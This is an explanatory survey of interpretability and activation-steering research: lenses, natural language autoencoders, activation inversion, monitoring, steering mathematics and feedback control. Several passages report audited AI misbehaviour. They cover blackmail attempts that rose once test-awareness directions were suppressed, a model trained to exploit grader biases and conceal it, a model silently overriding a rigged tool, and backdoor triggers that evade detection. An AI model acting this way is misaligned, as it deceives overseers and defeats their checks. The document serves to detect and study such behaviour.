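Averaging a vector's effects across contexts separates what the vector represents from how the model uses it in one context. Suppose a small change to a vector raises the later score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten contexts. The same change raises the score of "8" by 10 in one context, a question about legs, and does not change it in the other nine. "8" rises more than "spider" in the question about legs, but the average increase across all ten contexts is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "8".

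An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix directly, which amounts to replacing J(k) with the identity matrix. The two methods agree in the last few layers. The J-lens also gives meaningful results in earlier layers, except in roughly the first third of the model, where even its readouts are mostly noise. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and largely discards the groups that produce poor readouts. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

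Each row of UJ(k) is a direction associated with one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together can cover the whole activation space. The J-space is therefore defined as the set of vectors that a few of them, usually no more than 25, can form with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

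That small share had a disproportionate effect on Claude's answers. The researchers built vectors for various concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into its J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the experiment that had changed Claude's chosen sport from soccer to rugby, this time with a range of categories. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among Claude's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same size.

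This result partly follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words. A test with two-step questions, like the one about the spider's legs, avoids most of this circularity. Swapping the J-space parts of the vectors that represent the unspoken step changed the answer to match in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainders but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the remainders' effect had therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

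*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also gives an example of a correct readout that the model does not use for the task at hand. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts regardless of the question. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one made Claude call the language French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But Claude still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. Across eight passages, only some of the tasks depended on this direction.

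The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers to see what else depends on the J-space. They kept the directions for tokens that Claude was about to write, so as not to suppress the answer. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It barely affected Claude's ability to answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, or find an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the written text then contained intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

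The lens can also help audit a model's behaviour. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything in the blackmail scenario, the readouts as it read the emails included "leverage" at the mention of the affair and "survival" at the planned shutdown. They also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that Claude had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude's reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. If the edit had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. So recognising the test was one reason for Claude's good behaviour, but Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most of the edited runs.

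The best baseline for detecting a hidden objective is a similar model without that objective. Anthropic trained one model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readouts at the start of this model's replies, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens did not show either word in the model with the objective.

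The lens also detected changes of character. When Claude played another role, or continued a transcript in which the Assistant had drifted from its normal behaviour, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly just before its reply. They did not in ordinary conversations, or in the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude.

A model may have a hidden plan even if the readout shows no sign of one. Each direction corresponds to a single token, so the lens can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. The researchers also warn that a misaligned behaviour might become so practised that it bypasses the J-space, much as writing in Spanish does.

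### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

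average of |h − R(z)|², where V writes z from h

The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression. Gradients cannot pass back through written words, so the verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that give a smaller reconstruction error.

This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable. Early attempts that started from plain copies of the model were unstable, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at a given point. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60–80% after the main training. Most of the information must lie in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions rather than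 in a private code between the two copies, because paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly.

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

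In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and used that result instead of the tool's. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features affect an output, supported this explanation. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

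Researchers can use the reconstructor to test a description causally. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activation vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. At a suitable strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but the edit worked only about half the time.

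Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might just have promoted that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered with the difference, Claude gave more odd numbers than when they steered with a random vector. The description appears to have captured Claude's information about the reward. However, Claude's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

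The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can include false claims. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Checking many such claims against the input showed that general themes were more reliable than specific details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to verify individual claims. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked against the input.

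The researchers approached this problem indirectly, by varying how much reason Claude had to suspect a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This rule flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions at Anthropic, the baseline, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. Steering Claude towards or away from awareness changed the percentage flagged in the expected direction, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

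Such a percentage is useful only for comparisons. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would produce at least one in 39% of harmless transcripts. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, probably because 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long transcript.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents that were investigating a version of the model with concealed grading biases. The agents found the cause of its behaviour without access to its training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbaliser was a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the biases. Some of the information in the descriptions may have come from those weights instead of the activations.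 The descriptions can still give an auditor leads, but they do not prove that the activations contained the information.

### Activation inversion

Another approach is to write an example that produces a given activation, instead of a description of it. Anyone can then check the example by running it through the original model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to do this. The copy receives a direction v and writes a text x, which earns the score

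s(v,x) = the highest cosine similarity between v and any h(k,t) when the original model reads x

The training needs neither human labels nor a second network to judge the result. It starts with directions paired with suitable texts, then uses reinforcement learning to reward texts with higher scores. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a related design in which an adapter converts one activation into several artificial tokens and a decoder turns these into a sentence.

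De Schamphelaere and colleagues centred the activations before testing. On activations left out of training, the first text their system wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the target, and the best of 64 texts had 0.87. The best match in 10 million tokens of existing text reached only 0.60.

They also compared the methods on two practical tasks. In one, a language model saw a method's output for a steering vector and had to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates. In the other, the method's output had to name the unstated step in a factual question.

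| Method, applied to Qwen3.6-27B | Steering concepts identified | Unspoken steps named |
|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 81.5% |
| Jacobian lens at one layer | 85.3% | 20.7% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 31.5% |

The difference between the top two methods on steering vectors is within the margin of error. NLAs did much better at naming unspoken steps, though their texts were about four times as long and so had more chances to include the right word. Combining J-lens readouts from eight layers raised the J-lens score on unspoken steps to 41.3%.

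Running a generated example through the model confirms that the text produces the intended direction, but a reader still has to work out which aspect of the text is responsible. Generated examples also tend to be too similar. Feature descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the other passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text. For 6.5% of the sparse autoencoder features tested, none of 64 attempts produced a text that activated the feature.

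The method has particular trouble with exact triggers. Backdoors built into the model responded either to a topical word, such as "Norway", or to a three-digit code. When the method was given the direction that detected the trigger, 69% of the texts it generated named the topical word, but none named the code. An auditor could therefore find nothing suspicious in a direction that responds to a password.

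A match also doesn't establish what a model intends. The generated examples named a topic 24% of the time when a prompt told Qwen to focus on it while writing an unrelated sentence, but 57% of the time when the prompt merely told Qwen to mention it. The method may therefore pick up whatever the prompt makes prominent, whether or not the model is concentrating on it.

### Monitoring in production

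People usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic expects this to catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months.

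Lindsey adds that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent because ordinary monitoring is expected to weaken. One obstacle for NLAs is the amount of computation they need, since they generate about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, whereas projecting a vector of 4,096 numbers onto a known direction takes 4,096 multiplications and some addition. Projection could select the passages worth describing in full, though it would miss problems for which nobody has a direction.

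A monitor for rare misbehaviour also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 in a million conversations involve serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every million conversations, it would flag 9 of the 10 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, which someone would have to rule out by other means.

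## How is an activation vector changed to change behaviour?

Most steering methods add a multiple of a steering vector to an activation vector h, but there are several other ways to turn h into a new vector h′. The methods differ in how they affect the vector's norm and its projection onto the chosen direction.

The examples below use h = (3,4) and v = (1,0). The projection p = h·v is 3, and the norm of h is 5. The part of h perpendicular to v is (0,4), which in a real model would contain most of the other information h represents.

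### Operations on a single vector

The simplest operation is adding a fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

This adds α to the projection and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. With α = 2, h becomes (5,4). The square of the new norm is |h|² + 2αp + α² = 25 + 12 + 4 = 41, so the norm rises from 5 to about 6.4. Addition can also shorten a vector. For example, α = −2 gives (1,4), which has a norm of about 4.1.

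Removing a direction, also called ablation, subtracts whatever projection is present:

h′ = h − pv

Removing the component along v turns h into (0,4), with a norm of 4. It would also turn (1,4) into (0,4), whereas subtracting a fixed 3v would overshoot to (−2,4). But zero is not always a neutral value. If ordinary activations have projections of around 3, removing the component makes the vector unusual. Setting the projection to 3 would also erase the information, but would keep the vector closer to ordinary activations.

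The formula for setting a projection to a value c is

h′ = h + (c − p)v

With c = 5, h becomes (5,4), the same result as adding 2v. But for the vector (7,4), adding 2v gives (9,4), while setting its projection to 5 gives (5,4).

Capping changes a vector only if its projection is outside a chosen range. It uses the formula for setting, with c equal to the value in the range closest to p. A range from −2 to 2 turns h into (2,4), and a range from 0 to 5 leaves it unchanged. Capping suits a developer who wants to stop unusual behaviour without affecting normal replies. Christina Lu and colleagues used it to keep models from drifting too far from the assistant end of their Assistant Axis.

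An affine map multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant:

h′ = Mh + b

Addition, removal and setting are all special cases of the affine map Mh + b. For removal, M = I − vvᵀ and b = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Affine maps can also change how widely projections spread. Suppose that projections average 2 with a standard deviation of 1 on examples without a property, and average 3 with a standard deviation of 2 on examples with it. Replacing each projection p with 2p − 1 gives the first group the same average and spread as the second, and turns h into (5,4). Adding v would match only the average.

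Rotation changes the projection to a value q while keeping the norm constant:

h′ = qv + √(|h|² − q²) n

Here n is the unit vector along the perpendicular part of h. With q = 4, the square root is √(25 − 16) = 3, and h becomes (4,3). The perpendicular part shrinks from 4 to 3, so every concept perpendicular to v loses a quarter of its strength.

Projection onto a subspace keeps only the part of the vector inside that subspace. If the subspace is the line along v, h becomes (3,0). Since this can discard a lot of information that the model needs, some researchers use a softer version called a conceptor, which is a matrix computed from examples with the desired property:

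C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the average of hhᵀ over the examples, and the number a, called the aperture, controls how much of h the conceptor keeps. Along a principal direction of R in which the average squared activation is s, the conceptor multiplies that component of h by s/(s + a⁻²). If a = 1 and s is 9 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so h = (3, 4) becomes (2.7, 2).

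| Operation | Result for (3,4) | Projection | Norm | Result for (7,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 2v | (5,4) | 5 | 6.4 | (9,4) |
| Removing v | (0,4) | 0 | 4 | (0,4) |
| Setting the projection to 5 | (5,4) | 5 | 6.4 | (5,4) |
| Capping between −2 and 2 | (2,4) | 2 | 4.5 | (2,4) |
| Affine map, p to 2p − 1 | (5,4) | 5 | 6.4 | (13,4) |
| Rotating to a projection of 4 | (4,3) | 4 | 5 | (4,7) |
| Projecting onto the line along v | (3,0) | 3 | 3 | (7,0) |
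| Conceptor with factors 0.9 and 0.5 | (2.7,2) | 2.7 | 3.4 | (6.3,2) |

Setting and capping respond to the current projection, an idea that feedback controllers take further by correcting a measured error repeatedly.

### Layer, position and strength

An edit has to come late enough for the model to be using the direction, but early enough for later layers to respond. Ignoring the final rescaling, adding αv after the last layer changes each token's score by α times the dot product of v with that token's unembedding vector, so it favours much the same words whatever the context. If the vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers can combine it with information from the text.

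The effects of steering at several layers can accumulate. Adding 2v at three consecutive layers turns (3,4) into (9,4) if the layers themselves add nothing. Removing v at one layer may not keep it out of the residual stream, because a later layer can add a component along v again. Researchers who want to keep a direction out therefore often remove it at every layer.

Researchers usually apply steering at every token the model generates, but changing only the prompt's activations can also work, because the altered keys and values remain in the cache. The generated text also prolongs the effect, since an angry sentence produced by steering makes more angry text likely even if the steering stops.

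Researchers generally choose the strength by trial. Im and Li tried six multiples of each vector, from 0.5 to 3, on one set of questions and reported results on another. When they added the best multiple of the difference-of-means vector, the model chose the answer that showed corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, 90% of the time. When they subtracted the best multiple, it chose that answer 16% of the time. The effect on wealth-seeking was smaller, with rates of 62% and 28%.

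Too large a change degrades the text, partly because the model rescales its vectors before each attention and MLP step. Suppose two activations of length 5 are perpendicular to each other and to v. Adding 15v to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9, and rescaling them to length 5 then shrinks their original content to 32% of its former strength. Later layers can barely distinguish contexts, which may be why strongly steered models often repeat a word or phrase.

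Large changes can also trigger parts of the network that would normally be inactive. A neuron with the activation ReLU(p − 8) outputs 0 at p = 3 and still outputs 0 after 2v is added, but adding 10v raises its output to 5. Non-linear steps like this can let one direction steer towards different tasks at different strengths, as in Hewitt's experiment described earlier. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered towards separate tasks when used alone and towards an unrelated third task when added together. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, the result does not show how often ordinary steering vectors interfere in this way, but it does mean that researchers have to test combinations of vectors even after testing each one.

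### Should steering keep the norm fixed?

Supporters of rotation assume that a concept's strength depends on the angle between h and v, and that keeping the norm constant keeps the text fluent. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested both assumptions on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on positive or negative sentiment.

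To find out whether the concepts are encoded in the activation vector's direction or its norm, they trained three linear probes for each concept, one on the full vector, one on the vector rescaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. The probes on rescaled vectors worked almost as well as those on full vectors, while the probes on the norm did little better than guessing. Nearly all the linearly readable information about these concepts is therefore in the vector's direction.

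The researchers then compared six steering methods using the same difference-of-means direction. In each model, they edited the activations at every token in a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. Some methods make the same change at every token, while others adjust the change so that every token's activation reaches the same cosine similarity with v.

| Method | Example for (3,4) | New norm | Same cosine at every token? |
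|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition of 2v | (5,4) | 6.4 | No |
| Fixed addition of 2v, rescaled to the old norm | (3.9,3.1) | 5 | No |
| Addition to reach a cosine of 0.8 | (5.3,4) | 6.7 | Yes |
| Rotation to a cosine of 0.8 | (4,3) | 5 | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed 20 degrees | (4.2,2.7) | 5 | No |
| Rotation to a cosine of 0.8, then scaling by 1.2 | (4.8,3.6) | 6 | Yes |

Rotation to a target cosine strongly changed the measured behaviour, even at a moderate target of 0.5. But at high targets it greatly increased perplexity on ordinary text and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Addition to the same target did much less damage, although the two methods produce vectors with the same direction. In the clearest test, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 and varied only the norm. Making the vectors 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while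 the behaviour scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. They tried no increase above 20%, so the best increase could be larger.

Keeping the norm fixed is therefore not always right, at least for strong edits. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects how much information a token's vector can hold, so a strong concept crowds out other information unless the vector grows. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rescaling in Llama models, which makes the input to the next step the same even if the vector is lengthened. Length does matter when the model adds that step's output back to the stream, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less. Extra length may therefore help by limiting how much later layers can disturb the stream when they process an unusual vector.

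Rescaling the vector to its old norm after fixed addition made little difference to behaviour or fluency. Rotation by a fixed angle also keeps the norm, but it raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition did. The effect of the norm seems to depend on how a method distributes the change among tokens. All these results come from one layer per model and one way of finding directions, so they do not establish which norm would suit other cases.

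### When is steering the same as changing the weights?

Suppose a layer adds Wx + b to the residual stream, where x is its input, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias, a learned vector that is the same for every input. Steering with a fixed vector v at strength α, applied after this step, changes the sum to Wx + (b + αv). This is equivalent to changing the bias to b + αv, provided that the steering applies at every position and always has the same strength. If a developer steers only the generated tokens, or only some conversations, no fixed bias is equivalent.

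Editing the weights can also remove the component along v. Replacing W with (I − vvᵀ)W, and the bias b with (I − vvᵀ)b, stops that step from writing along v. Making the same edit to the embeddings and to every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream keeps the stream's projection onto v at zero throughout. Capping and rotation are non-linear, so no fixed change to a single matrix can reproduce them.

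Many current models have no biases, but changing their weights can still act like adding one. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Syed used gradients to find the weights that most affected this repetition, and many of them multiplied activations that hardly varied. One such activation averaged −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so changing its outgoing weights by a vector d adds about −2.69d to the stream at every position.

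Syed tested this explanation by training only the outgoing weights of four nearly constant activations in the first three layers. He then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors, one per layer. The unedited model solved 11.5% of 96 mathematics problems, the edited model 42.7%, and the unedited model with the three vectors 45.8%. The vectors did not fully reproduce the edit, since the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edit.

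Most weight changes do depend on context. If W becomes W + ΔW, the layer adds an extra ΔWx, which varies with x. The simplest case is a rank-one change, ΔW = uzᵀ, where u and z are vectors:

extra output = (z·x)u

The direction u is fixed, but the strength z·x depends on the input. With z = (0.5,−0.5), the input (4,0) adds 2u, (0,4) subtracts 2u, and (2,2) adds nothing.

The equivalence between steering and weight changes has limits, because the two can act on different quantities. A transformer block takes x and produces x + F(x). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that steering after the block acts on the whole sum, while fine-tuning the block changes only F(x). If x is 3 and F(x) is 4, doubling the sum gives 14, but doubling F(x) gives 11. In the paper's experiments, training both kinds of change together worked better than training either alone.

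Researchers now convert steering vectors into weight edits, and weight changes into steering vectors. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn steering vectors into edits of individual components. They argue that a small part of the model often governs a behaviour and that a uniform change has unnecessary side effects. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from weight changes, using a first-order approximation. It reports better control than existing steering methods, including when it combines several behaviours. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* finds directions among the weights themselves. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. The result plays the same role as a difference of means, and the method has been used to reduce sycophancy.

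### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In November 2026, a widely read paper led to a dispute over whether an AI system had edited another model's weights in a new way or had rediscovered steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write neural network weights.

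Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra derived the direction for repetition described earlier, here called u, from only four pairs of texts. In each of two layers, 15 and 19, it then picked the 64 MLP neurons that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. It changed each of their output vectors w to

w′ = w − 6(u·w)u

The factor of 6 reverses the part of w along u and makes it five times as large, while a factor of 1 would remove it. For example, if u = (1,0) and w = (0.5,2), then w′ is (−2.5,2). When the neuron's activation is 2, its contribution changes from (1,4) to (−5,4), a shift of −6u. When the activation is 0.1, the shift is only −0.3u.

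Together, the edited neurons in a layer add a multiple of u that depends linearly on their current activations. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the edit as a special case of context-dependent steering. Syed's measurements support this description. In the original model, the chosen neurons' output along u was about 40% to 56% larger on looping text than on reasoning that the model finished, so the edit steers more strongly when the model is looping.

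Astra's own trials suggest that the direction matters. On practice problems, the unedited model got about 9% right. Removing u from the output of every MLP neuron in the two layers raised this to 33%, and the final edit reached 55%, compared with 12.5% for an edit along a random direction. Barry found suitable strengths without a frontier model, using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose changes that push looping tokens away from u while barely affecting productive ones. With Astra's direction, this method matched Astra's results while changing about an eighth as many weights. With a direction found by a simple repetition detector, the method scored 47.8% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the vector that determines how strongly to push.

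It can matter whether the strength depends on context. In Syed's comparison, an edit of 1,398 weights, many of them attached to nearly constant activations, made the model stop much sooner than Astra's edit did.

| Edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Correct within 4,096 tokens | Correct within 32,768 tokens | Answers finished | Finished answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed's 1,398-weight edit | 39.5% | 45.7% | 87.6% | 52.2% |
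| Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% | 67.8% | 76.8% |

Combining Astra's edit with a larger edit of Syed's, applied at half strength, raised the score to 62.2% at the longer limit. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning, while the half-strength edit makes the model stop once it is done. The two edits also differ in their layers and directions, so context-dependence may not explain all of the difference between them.

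The model gained less mathematical ability than the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% suggests. With its separate reasoning stage switched off, the unedited model already scored 41.0% in Syed's tests. Most of the improvement came from removing an obstacle to using an ability the model already had. The same approach did not improve a small Gemma model's mathematics, and that model rarely loops.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the original account gives the impression that Astra worked just by looking at the weights. In the Qwen experiment, Astra could write Python programs and run the model on up to 50 batches of text. It did change the weights, so "weight edit" is an accurate description of the result. But it did so by finding a contrastive direction, testing several strengths and keeping the one that worked best, which is how human researchers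 usually develop steering vectors.

### Steering in pre-release audits

Developers also use steering to test models they intend to release unsteered. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing internal representations associated with recognising tests and then repeating the tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately in some cases. Blackmail attempts similarly increased when researchers removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional".

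Such an audit needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size, because any large edit might disrupt a model's good behaviour. Auditors must also check that the steered model still writes coherently and can still carry out the harmful action. Otherwise, a low rate of misbehaviour might only mean that the edit made the model less capable.

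## Does feedback control work better than adding a fixed vector?

In tests so far, feedback control has often, but not always, changed behaviour more than adding a fixed vector while doing less damage to the output. A fixed vector shifts the activation by the same amount for every prompt, whereas a feedback controller measures the activation first and adjusts the shift according to how far the activation is from its target. Elaborate controllers don't consistently work better than simple ones.

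### Layers as time steps

Most of this work uses layer time. The state is the last token's activation vector h(k), which is complete only within a single forward pass, and the control input is the vector u(k) that the controller adds:

h(k+1) = F(h(k)) + u(k)

F stands for the next layer, which is different at every step.

*Physical AI* (2026) calls a controller open-loop if it chooses its input without measuring the outcome during the run, and closed-loop if it uses such measurements to revise the input. Suppose that two prompts have projections of 1 and 6 on some direction, and that the target is 5. The projections are 1.5 too low on average. An open-loop controller that adds 1.5 to both gets 2.5 and 7.5, each 2.5 away from the target. A closed-loop controller adds 4 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, so both reach 5.

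At a single layer, feedback control just sets a projection. Over many layers it does more, because the controller measures again after each layer has altered the result. Feedback can also increase the error. If a controller corrects every error by 2.5 times its size, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in size.

### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

A PID controller, a type widely used in industry, adds up three correction terms. The proportional term is a multiple of the current error, the integral term is a multiple of the sum of past errors, and the derivative term is a multiple of the latest change in the error.

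A proportional term alone can leave a permanent error. Suppose the model adds 1 to the error at every layer, and the controller removes half of the current error. Once the error is 2, the controller removes 1, the model adds 1, and the error stays at 2. Adding an integral term of 0.1 times the sum of past errors fixes this. The sum grows towards 10, where the integral term alone cancels the 1 that the model adds at each layer. Starting from 2, the error takes ten layers to reach zero and then overshoots slightly, because the sum is by then a little too large. A derivative term limits the overshoot by weakening the controller's correction while the error is falling.

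Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, argue that Activation Addition and several other steering methods are proportional controllers, and so leave this kind of permanent error. They treat the difference of means at each layer, r(k), as the error. Their method, PID Steering, adds the vector

u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki (sum of r at all earlier layers) + Kd (r(k) − r(k−1))

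where Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers that set the strength of each term. If the difference along some direction is 4, 3 and 2 at three successive layers, and the strengths are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third of these layers is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65. In the main version of the method, the researchers compute the vectors one layer at a time, with the steering at earlier layers already switched on. Each vector therefore corrects what the earlier ones left over.

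One test of PID Steering used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to write offensive text. A classifier judged 4.17% of Gemma-2-2B's unsteered continuations toxic. Mean-AcT, which also computes its vectors layer by layer but has only the proportional term, reduced this to 0.68%, and PID Steering reduced it to 0.51%. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 5.80% unsteered, 1.21% with Mean-AcT and 0.72% with PID Steering. PID Steering's improvements over Mean-AcT are no larger than the reported variation between runs.

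PID Steering also uses feedback only while the researchers are designing the vectors. The error is an average over a dataset, so the finished vectors are the same for every prompt. In the example above, the method would add 1.5 to both projections. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore describes PID Steering as effectively open-loop. PID Steering's results are evidence that control theory can help design fixed vectors, but they provide little evidence about whether feedback during the run is better.

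### The linear quadratic regulator

A PID controller reacts to errors without predicting what the next layer will do to them. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from 1960, uses a linear model of the system to make that prediction. It chooses the corrections that minimise a total made up of the squared deviations from the target and the squared sizes of the corrections.

Suppose that the present deviation is 1 and that the next layer doubles it, so that

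next deviation = 2 × 1 + u

cost = (next deviation)² + u²

With no correction, the deviation is 2 and the penalty (the squared deviation plus the squared correction) is 4. Cancelling the deviation completely takes u = −2, which also gives a penalty of 4. The best choice is u = −1, which leaves a deviation of 1 and gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the layer halved the deviation instead of doubling it, the best correction would be only −0.25, because the layer itself would reduce the deviation to 0.5.

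With more layers to come, a deviation is worth correcting earlier. Suppose that a second layer also doubles the deviation, and that the same costs apply there. The cheapest way to handle a deviation d at that layer costs 2d², as the one-step example shows. The total cost at the earlier layer is therefore

u² + (2 + u)² + 2(2 + u)²

The total is lowest at u = −1.5, where it equals 3. At u = −1, the best choice for one step, the total is 4.

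LQR repeats this calculation backwards from the last layer. Let S be the future cost of a deviation of 1 at the next layer, a the factor by which the layer multiplies deviations, Q the weight on deviations and R the weight on corrections. Then

G = aS / (S + R)

S for the layer before = Q + a²SR / (S + R)

and the best correction for a deviation d is −Gd. In the example, a is 2 and both weights are 1. S starts at 1, which gives G = 1, and the next step back gives S = 3 and G = 1.5. For activation vectors, a becomes the layer's Jacobian, S and G become matrices, and the procedure is otherwise the same.

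### How Activation-LQR works

Skifstad and colleagues apply LQR to language models in Activation-LQR. At each layer, they compute the difference between the mean activations for desired and undesired examples, such as non-toxic and toxic prompts. This difference has direction v(k) and length m(k). The setpoint for the projection onto v(k) is λm(k), and the user chooses one λ for all layers. If the means are 5 apart at one layer and 40 apart at another, λ = 1.5 gives setpoints of 7.5 and 60. A single setpoint would be too high for some layers and too low for others.

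This rule depends only on how far apart the two groups are, not on where they lie. If the average projections were 10 for undesired examples and 15 for desired ones, λ = 1 would give a setpoint of 5, which is below both. The user therefore has to find a suitable λ by trial.

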